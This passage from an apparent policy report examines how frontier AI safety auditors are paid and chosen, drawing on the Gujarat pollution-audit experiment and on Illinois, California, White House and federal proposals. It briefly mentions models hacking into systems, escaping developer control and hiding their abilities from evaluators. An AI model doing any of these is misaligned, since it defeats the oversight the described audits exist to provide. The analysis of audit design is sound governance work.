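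Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of payment. The first compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The second found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Disagreements between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

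Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's. It is still relevant to AI audits because a credit rating, like a safety audit, is a judgement about something that may never happen. Rating agencies also had reputations to protect, but that didn't keep them honest. After the financial crisis, American law restricted the other services that agencies could sell to their clients, but borrowers still paid for their ratings.

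### From chimneys to frontier models

The conflict of interest exists in AI too. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the audited party pays for most outside audits of algorithms. But the bias may take a different form. Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, and nobody has shown that a frontier evaluator has done that. An AI auditor who wants to be invited back is more likely to accept a narrow scope or soften a sentence, which a second set of measurements would not reveal. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI admitted that concern about future access had influenced their drafting.

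Random assignment needs plenty of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. In AI, perhaps only two or three groups can check a particular biological risk, and one of them may have ties to the developer. The developer can then guess who will audit it and will soon meet the same auditors again. A frontier auditor also needs a long time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning the job takes that long. Longer assignments would also limit how many outsiders learn each developer's secrets.

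Re-testing can also work for parts of an AI audit. A second team can run the same evaluation on the same model if the developer keeps that version available, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack. The team can also recheck whether two named people reviewed a safety case every quarter. Because there are so few developers, re-testing a fifth of the findings in every audit would make more sense than repeating a fifth of the audits.

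But no instrument can measure whether a developer's argument for releasing a model was good enough. If a second expert disagrees with the first, either may be right. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for predicting what their colleagues will say, and an auditor who spots a danger everyone else missed would lose money.

AI tools could make re-testing cheaper but less independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system under audit may share its blind spots. If the developer's AI reviewer and the auditor's each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both. That rises to between five and six in a hundred if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5.

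Factories in Gujarat cleaned up when an honest report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. Under the voluntary arrangements, no AI auditor has a regulator with that kind of power behind it, so a better way of paying auditors might produce franker reports without making developers more careful. Publishing the reports could partly make up for this if customers or investors read them and act on them.

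The direction of the Gujarat result probably holds for AI, since there is little reason to think AI auditors are immune to a pressure that affected pollution engineers and rating agencies. The 80% figure does not carry over, because it depended on cheap re-tests, which would cover only the more routine parts of a frontier audit.

### Who could punish the auditor

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, but they did not recommend a specific one. The proposals differ most in who could penalize an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

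| Source of the money | Who chooses the auditor | Who could punish an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, at market rates | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next time |
| A voluntary pooled fund | The fund | The developers, by cutting their contributions or leaving |
| A compulsory levy | A separate administrator | The administrator or the public body that oversees it, by withholding future work |
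| Donors | The auditor chooses its own projects | The donors, by not renewing their grants |
| An insurer | The insurer | The developer, by changing insurer |
| Investors | The investors | Existing shareholders, who lose money if the news gets out |

Letting developers choose their auditors and pay them market rates is the simplest arrangement and brings in the most auditors quickly, but it is also the system that failed in Gujarat. A developer could instead pay for an auditor chosen by someone else. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert and appoint the expert itself, while the firm pays. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could complain about its auditor but could not replace it.

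Paying the auditor through a trust is another way to limit the developer's control. Meta set up a trust with $130 million for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company has removed or left up. Meta cannot take the money back, and trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the trust needs topping up, so a board that displeased Meta enough could eventually run out of money.

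Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want each leading company to pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate would come to $10–50 million per company. Even $10 million would pay for more than a dozen basic audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, so no single developer could dismiss an assessor. But the fund would have so few large contributors that losing one would seriously reduce its funding. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund.

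Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which auditors are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay them as they finished each stage. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget. A developer could object to an auditor who had a documented conflict or lacked qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Auditors would not earn more for finding more faults, so they would have no financial reason to exaggerate.

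One of their models, the American accounting board that inspects auditors, is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its levy on listed companies pays for the inspectors, while the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews are a closer precedent, because they help pay the people who judge the product.

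A levy moves the power to punish an auditor from the developer to the levy's administrator and whoever oversees it. That would be a clear improvement if they were neutral. After the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, an auditor might reasonably wonder whether it would lose the next assignment if it cleared a company the government disliked. Published rules and some rotation among qualified auditors would reduce that risk. Mixed funding might help too. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the American government and the motor industry, and committees independent of both assess its research.

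Donations let METR refuse company money, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. An auditor who found the risks trivial might also struggle to raise money from donors who give because they are worried about AI.

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which Brundage and colleagues think gives them a strong reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer cares about the losses it has to pay for, and it pays only up to the policy's limit. The worst outcomes in a developer's safety framework would cause losses far above any such limit. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could cause harm everywhere at once, which makes them hard to insure, and that the incentive would only work with strong liability laws. An insurer competing for a developer's business might also ask for a less demanding audit.

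Investors want to know about a company's problems before they buy its shares, but once they own the shares, they would rather keep those problems private. An audit for investors might therefore be accurate but unpublished, and of little use to the public.

None of these changes would by itself give an auditor access to a frontier developer. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure, but a frontier developer can usually still refuse an audit, whoever pays for it.

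## Developers choosing their own auditors in Illinois and under the White House accord

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the state can fine any that don't. On September 29, 2026, six companies also promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, but no law requires them to keep that promise. Under both arrangements, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat used to do.

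### What the Illinois law requires

The Act (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Summaries of the Act give different starting dates because its requirements begin at different times. LegiScan lists January 1, 2027 as the effective date, while a local news article, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that lawmakers moved the date from 2027 to 2028. Under the statute, from January 1, 2027, developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. The duty to hire an auditor begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the size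 thresholds, whichever is later. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the same date for audits. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could come much later.

Its wording on auditors is short:

| Subject | The Act's words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models" | How much experience is enough |
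| Method | "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards |
| Conflicts of interest | No audit if either side "has a financial interest in the other party" | Whether a sales deal or a research grant counts |
| Payment | The developer may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results" | Whether the hope of being hired again matters |
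| Conclusion | Whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section" | How confident the auditor must be |

Some of this wording came from late amendments. According to the local report, the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications in response to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, one of the companies that will be audited.

The audit covers compliance with "this Section," which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of its internal risks, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The section also sets the rules on hiring an auditor, so in principle the auditor has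 to check whether its own appointment was lawful. The audit does not cover the duty to tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in another section.

The audit is a review of compliance, as Homewood and colleagues use the word. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds and chooses safeguards, but the Act sets no minimum for either. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had faithfully followed a weak framework, and would have no duty to report that the framework was weak.

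Auditors may also have too little access. They can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention interviews or using the models, whereas auditors of online platforms in Europe have a right to question staff. An Illinois auditor could argue that it can't produce the "detailed assessment" of internal controls that the Act requires without interviewing staff. The developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which would make it harder to keep evidence for a signed opinion.

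The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the methods, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer receives the report first, and within 30 days must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The developer can redact trade secrets, among other permitted grounds, and must explain its redactions as far as it safely can.

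Officials can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep the redactions even then, so the Attorney General might have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important findings. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from the state's public records law. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports.

### Who could take the job in Illinois

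In Illinois, the developer decides whether a firm meets the conditions for auditors, and nobody approves the choice in advance. The Attorney General can go to court later if the developer chose badly.

A large accounting firm would probably qualify on competence, particularly if it had already worked with specialists from a group like Apollo Research. The ban on financial interests would be a bigger obstacle. McDermott reads the ban as covering any financial interest except payment for the audit, in which case PwC could hardly audit OpenAI while reselling ChatGPT. If the ban covers only ownership, PwC could do both. EY audits the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, so securities rules already forbid it to own shares in either. It would therefore pass an ownership test more easily than many firms with no connection to those companies.

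The ban sets no minimum holding, so a literal reading would disqualify a firm that held a single share in the developer. The same reading causes the difficulty with university endowments. A court might well ignore a tiny holding, but a cautious firm would want to know whether a court would before signing a contract.

Accenture, which Anthropic has already hired as an embedded evaluator, would be a borderline case under the ban. The two companies do a lot of business together, but that doesn't give either one a stake in the other. Accenture could therefore qualify under the narrow reading, even though it has a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

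METR would do better on money and technical expertise. It takes no money from developers, and its free use of their models gives it no stake in the companies. It would have more trouble with the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which American accountants use for their rules on auditing financial statements. METR would need an accounting firm's help if legislators meant those rules, but could point to its published methods if they only meant sound practice. Because the Act requires developers to publish audit reports, METR would be free of the veto Anthropic held over its reviews last spring. But much of the work would be checking paperwork against a framework, and METR has mostly chosen to study risk instead.

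Universities employ many people with the right expertise, but a new consortium might struggle to show "demonstrated competence" in auditing. Research grants from a developer raise the same question as PwC's sales of ChatGPT.

Government institutes are the least likely candidates, although the Act doesn't clearly exclude them. It defines a "person" as nongovernmental, but its audit rule refers to a "third party", an undefined term. AISI won't certify systems, and CAISI's mandate doesn't include checking whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor could still use the institutes' test results.

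### The promise at the White House

The White House accord fits on two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, are not among them. The companies made four commitments:

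1. They will set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls are working.
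4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The structure closely resembles the one used to audit American listed companies' accounts. But the law makes the board's audit committee at those companies responsible for hiring the outside auditor, so that managers don't choose who checks their work.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

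The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the independence rules for auditors of listed companies, so he will know how detailed such rules can be. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

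By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

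These deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check, and before the committee that is supposed to oversee the auditor has met. Starting early could be useful if the auditor spots gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later be judging its own work. Four weeks is very little time to find a new auditor and agree on access, so companies will be tempted to use firms they already know.

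### Which auditors the companies have named

The published deadlines do not specify auditors. OpenAI has gone furthest in naming its own, since it presented its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as meeting its commitments under the accord. Anthropic chose Accenture 11 days before the accord and has since brought in METR. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) calls the choice of Accenture the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI development. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named auditors for the December deadline.

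A company can interpret the commitment loosely. OpenAI's list, for example, includes Goodfire, whose work is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

### Should the accord have defined an auditor?

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, independent checks on the quality of their work, and accreditation where appropriate.

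Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from the rules she proposes, as her article discloses. She is still right about the gap. Although her expertise is in assurance, she accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. That description is fair, and it is a reason not to adopt a rule that favours either group.

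As a sign of progress, she cites a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard report on a company's data controls with technical tests of its agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Repeating the tests is sensible because the products keep changing. But a business buying a customer-service agent needs different evidence from a government that wants to know whether an unreleased model could escape its developer's control.

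There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice of auditor open for now. Krywko reports that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A qualification written in 2026 might cover skills that matter little by 2028. It might also favor experience with formal audits and so exclude METR, which has done more of the relevant work than any accounting firm. If the six companies used different kinds of auditor, their audits would also provide evidence about which kind finds the most.

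Politics could make an official definition of independence worse. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators face attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. An administration that shared the critics' suspicions could write a definition that excluded these evaluators while allowing a developer's business partners to qualify.

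None of these arguments justifies secrecy. The accord could have let companies choose any auditor while requiring them to publish the auditor's name and financial ties, and the audit's scope and main conclusions. Without that information, outsiders could learn little from six companies trying different auditors. Illinois requires developers to publish most of it but allows redactions.

### A friendly firm with a narrow scope

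Suppose a developer with $1 billion in revenue wants an easy audit. It hires a small consultancy founded by the developer's former head of safety. She sold her shares in the developer when she left, and last year her firm helped write the safety framework it will now audit. The contract covers only whether the developer ran the promised biological tests on its public model. It excludes the security of the model weights and the more capable model that staff use internally. The fee is fixed, and the consultancy finds no problems.

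Nothing in the accord would stop this. The narrow scope seems to fall short of the third commitment, since an auditor who looks at one set of tests can't say whether the company's controls as a whole are working. But no outside body decides whether a company has met the commitment. The board committee could reject the report if its members were willing to challenge management, which may be harder at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against companies that mislead consumers by breaking public promises, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise this vague.

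The scope would break Illinois law, because an audit has to cover compliance with the whole section, including the parts about internal models and weights. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For this developer, the first fine would be at most 0.1% of a year's revenue, though the bad publicity might cost more.

The consultancy's friendliness is harder to challenge under the Illinois Act. The founder owns no shares, so the ban on financial interests probably doesn't apply. Europe's platform rules would bar her firm because of its recent work on the framework, but the Act has no waiting period. The Attorney General could argue that the audit was not "independent" and did not follow accepted standards, since accountants' rules treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence. A court would have to decide whether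 those rules bind a consultancy that employs no accountants. The report should at least disclose the earlier work as a conflict of interest, provided the consultancy recognises it as one.

The Illinois Act protects much better against a narrow audit than against a shallow one. A developer could keep the full scope but hire an auditor who reads the documents for every requirement, asks few questions, accepts the company's explanations and signs. The European rules require auditors to reach a high level of confidence, but Illinois has no explicit equivalent. Its only safeguard against a shallow audit is a vague reference to auditing standards.

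### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The Act's penalties also give developers a reason to look for that kind of auditor, because developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks and an honest audit report would give the Attorney General convenient evidence of a violation. Before signing a contract, a developer can ask several firms what they would examine and how they would interpret an ambiguous promise, then hire the one with the least troubling answers. The fixed fee doesn't prevent this, because firms can still win the contract by being lenient.

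A developer can also replace an auditor after a bad report, as X did when it dropped FTI. In Illinois the public could at least compare one year's signed report with the next. But a developer that expects a bad report can avoid publishing it by dismissing the auditor before it delivers anything, because the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report. The Act doesn't require the developer to disclose that an earlier auditor existed, and a confidentiality agreement might stop that auditor from talking.

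Under American securities law, a listed company that changes its financial auditor must promptly announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor about accounting or the scope of the audit. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure, and file the letter publicly. The Illinois Act has no similar rule for safety auditors, and the accord's deadlines require only that a company has hired one.

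## California's registration and designation of AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois does, but nobody there checks beforehand whether the auditor is competent.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 creates a more select group, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state designates because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency, which also oversees the state's own technology, will run both schemes.

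| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Lists AI auditors | Designates some auditors as IVOs |
| Deadline | Registry by January 1, 2029 | Criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| Who needs it | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit | Nobody |
| Does the state judge competence first? | No | Yes, using criteria it has yet to write |
| Exemption for accountants | Yes | No |

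### What registration involves

Registration is mostly paperwork. An auditor supplies its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of itself in at most 500 words, and a procedure that refers to any standards it uses. The Act requires no examination and lists no grounds for rejecting an applicant, though the agency can add rules by regulation.

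The Act covers any audit of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". The 2025 version of the bill covered only audits that a state law required, and no state law required any. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A voluntary audit of whether Anthropic had followed its framework would therefore probably be covered, but a test of how well a model writes computer viruses probably would not.

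A registered auditor must list in its report anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any important gaps in its access. This would make a shallow audit harder to hide. But the report goes to the audited company, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it. The Act also sets no fine for selling audits without registering, although California's general law on unfair business practices might provide one.

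### How the independence rules changed

Under the 2025 version, an auditor could not take a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that the bans were meant to prevent collusion.

The final Act bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply the day after it ends. Someone who left the company within the past 12 months can join the audit team unless their old job gave them a material role in the subject of the audit. For example, a salesperson who recently left OpenAI could help audit its biological safeguards, but an engineer who had recently built them could not.

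Dropping the ban on later employment is the more serious change. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can write a mild report and apply soon after the audit, without discussing a job during it. In the Act's defence, few people can do this work, and fewer might agree to if each audit ruled out a likely employer for a year. California also generally voids agreements that stop people from changing jobs, so the 2025 bill had to make an exception to state law.

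The rules on auditors' independence became broader. The 2025 bill barred auditors with a financial interest in the company, apart from their fee. The final Act also covers business, employment and other relationships that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. It forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, so a consultancy that had helped write a developer's safety framework could not then audit it. This is much clearer than the position in Illinois.

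The final Act also drops a list of circumstances in which auditors could disclose confidential information, such as an official inquiry by a regulator. Contracts and other laws will have to settle when auditors can disclose it. The Act protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct by the auditor, but not if they report misconduct by the developer.

### Why accountants got an exemption

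Licensed accountants and their firms must register like other auditors. The Act then treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the American accountants' professional code and standards for this kind of work. It treats their reports much the same way if the reports cover the required subjects. The exemption also covers a firm's employees acting within the scope of its permit, and it applies to any further professional standards the agency adopts for AI auditors.

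Discipline also differs between accountants and other auditors. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The agency investigates complaints about other auditors itself and can remove offenders from the register.

Legislators added the exemption in August 2026. The Assembly's final analysis doesn't give a reason, but accountants had been lobbying for something like it. In *California Counts on California CPAs* (2026), the accountants' society CalCPA asked lawmakers to build AI assurance on the profession's existing framework and warned against relying on providers "without comparable independence, professional standards, or regulatory oversight."

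CalMatters' *California Board of Accountancy* lists the accountants' regulator as opposed to AB 1405, and Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting* describes a discussion of how the state would oversee AI auditors who are not accountants. The exemption for accountants let them keep their own rules and regulator, which was much of what they wanted.

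There is a sensible case for exempting accountants, who already pass an examination, follow an ethics code and can lose their licences. A second set of rules might add cost without making them more honest. But an accountant's licence doesn't show that they can tell when a model is hiding its abilities. The ethics code requires professional competence only in general terms, and the Board of Accountancy would have to judge complaints about a subject it has little experience of.

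The two sets of rules could also produce different results. PwC resells ChatGPT, which might reasonably be expected to impair its independence from OpenAI under the Act's ordinary test. The accountants' code also restricts arrangements to distribute a client's products, but mainly when they are material to the firm or the client. PwC could argue that the reselling isn't material to a firm of its size, an argument that a small consultancy with the same arrangement couldn't make.

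Accounting firms therefore start with an advantage over nonprofits because they can use their existing procedures, while a group like METR must adapt to the Act and to whatever the agency adds later. Fees could widen the gap. The agency estimated that running the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year, and the Act lets it recover reasonable costs from auditors. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered $5 million, the average fee would be $50,000 a year. That is trivial for EY and affordable for METR, but a lot for a university team that does one audit a year.

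Despite the exemption for accountants, a nonprofit can still register and compete for the same audit. A developer that wants both a familiar kind of report and technical depth may hire an accounting firm that brings in specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggested.

### What it takes to become an IVO

SB 813 leaves the final criteria to the agency, but requires it to consider at least four things:

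- whether the organization can assess AI risks and identify the measurements and methods behind its assessment
- whether it employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so that money doesn't affect its judgement
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it and no company control over its conclusions

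An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the results. This prohibits a bonus for a clean report, but an IVO still has an incentive to please the company so that it will be hired again, and that incentive corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Under these procedures, it must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO might hold several developers' secrets. Each year an IVO must report its methods to the agency and the legislature, along with any changes in its funding or governance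 that affect its independence.

The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) objects that the criteria are too weak because they don't require minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation, or independent validation of the applicant's methods. The Alliance's members include OpenAI, which an IVO might assess, and EY, which might want to become an IVO. Its criticism of the wording is still fair, since the agency has to "consider" whether an applicant has enough technical experts but the law doesn't say how many are enough.

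The agency could set a stricter test after consulting its working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an assessor would need to see, but some will help choose the criteria for their own employers' assessors.

### Why a developer might hire one

SB 813 is voluntary, as the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, emphasises in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers do not have to use IVOs.

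An earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies a presumption against liability if a certified model caused harm, which was a strong incentive to seek certification. Under the final law, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under SB 813 is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. The Business Software Alliance complains that the law doesn't specify how the state identifies a standard, and fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits for protection in court. That pressure might be useful for safety, though a company that mainly wants evidence for court will prefer an auditor unlikely to find fault.

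### Auditors before standards

A California Chamber of Commerce representative told senators in July 2025 that if the state registered auditors before clear standards existed, audit quality would vary and the registry would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The Chamber and three technology trade groups also described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and wanted certified professionals who follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct.

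The Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and that registering AI auditors was a good first step. Assembly staff pointed out that audit firms had appeared after New York City began requiring audits of hiring software. They added that developers' tests of their own systems have no common standards either. Anthropic also supported the bill as a way to build a supply of qualified auditors.

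The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives the supporters' best argument. It lists several bills that failed or lost their audit requirements, and suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could do the audits. An earlier version of one of these bills, SB 53, would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said would give the industry time to grow. Little will happen if legislators wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits, and wait for standards before recognising auditors.

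SB 813 was supposed to supply the standards. Its June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to set both a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for safety. The Chamber argued that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. TechNet, another trade group, worried about conflicting rules in different states. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both standards, a change the Business Software Alliance welcomed.

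Industry groups complained that California had no standards, then opposed the body that would have written them. They prefer to leave the work to international standards organizations, which can draw on far more experts. But those organizations may not have a suitable standard for frontier safety audits by 2029. AB 1405 allows for this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

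The Chamber's warning therefore applies to the laws California enacted. Without a standard, careless auditors could be on the register alongside careful ones. The state's website must explain that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, but the Act does not require the advertisements to include that explanation.

### METR, a Big Four firm and a university team

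METR could register without much trouble. It might not need to, because it mostly measures risk rather than checking compliance with state law. If it did register, it would have to bring in experts in areas such as biological weapons before auditing a whole safety framework.

AB 1405 requires independent judgement in "preparing and reporting" findings. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that worry about future access had influenced their drafting. If METR made the same admission in a covered audit, it could support a complaint against METR. An auditor that felt the same pressure but didn't disclose it would be safer from complaints, which is a bad incentive.

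METR looks like a natural IVO because SB 813 asks for expertise in assessing AI risks. Its weak point is that it depends on developers to do its work. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplied both the credits for the investigation and the model used for much of the reading. METR could pay for the computing power next time, or use another company's model. Like every other applicant, it would still need the developer's cooperation to see anything confidential.

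AB 1405's exemption makes the process easier for a Big Four firm, but SB 813 has no equivalent. To become an IVO, the firm would have to show that it can assess AI risks, probably by bringing in outside specialists. It would also have to explain its dealings with developers. The agency would have to decide, for example, whether Deloitte's firm-wide use of Claude makes Deloitte operationally dependent on Anthropic.

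A university team could apply under either law. SB 813 explicitly includes academic institutions, while AB 1405 covers persons, partnerships and corporations, and most American universities are corporations of some kind. California's conflict-of-interest test is also easier for universities to meet than the Illinois ban, if that ban is read literally. A few Alphabet shares in a university's endowment would hardly affect a virologist's judgement, though a large grant from Google to the laboratory doing the audit might.

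The job rule would be awkward for doctoral students, who could not apply to the audited developer until they had finished their part of the audit. If the audit lasted a year, some would miss a hiring season. A university could use permanent staff instead, or set up a separate nonprofit with its own funding and registration.

### The Carnegie Endowment's advice

California still has to decide what these auditors would check. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting developers to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and that robust verification would help policymakers make better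 decisions.

They also say that California's early choices, including how detailed safety frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The level of detail matters a great deal to auditors because they can't check whether a developer has kept a vague promise.

The report's contributors also show how quickly experts in this field move to AI developers or government. Since finishing work on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Another writer has joined California's emergency services office. Under the final version of AB 1405, an auditor could make the same kind of move as soon as an audit ended.

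## Other proposals to license or accredit auditors

California's designation is voluntary, so a developer there can still hire an auditor whose competence nobody has checked. A bill in Congress would require a licence for anyone who assesses the largest developers. Other schemes let standards bodies, accountants, evaluators or the developers decide who can audit.

### A licence under the FRONTIER Act

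Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including its audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had never backed a federal requirement for outside assessment before.

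The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. This auditor would not need a licence. The bill's wording on the auditor's competence and financial interests is almost the same as the Illinois law's, but unlike that law, the bill would give the auditor an explicit right of access to staff and systems.

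A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. The bill therefore requires a licence to judge adequacy, which takes more expertise than checking compliance.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences. Applicants would not sit an examination. They would submit a plan covering:

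- the tests and methods they would use
- how they would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them
- how they would keep their methods up to date
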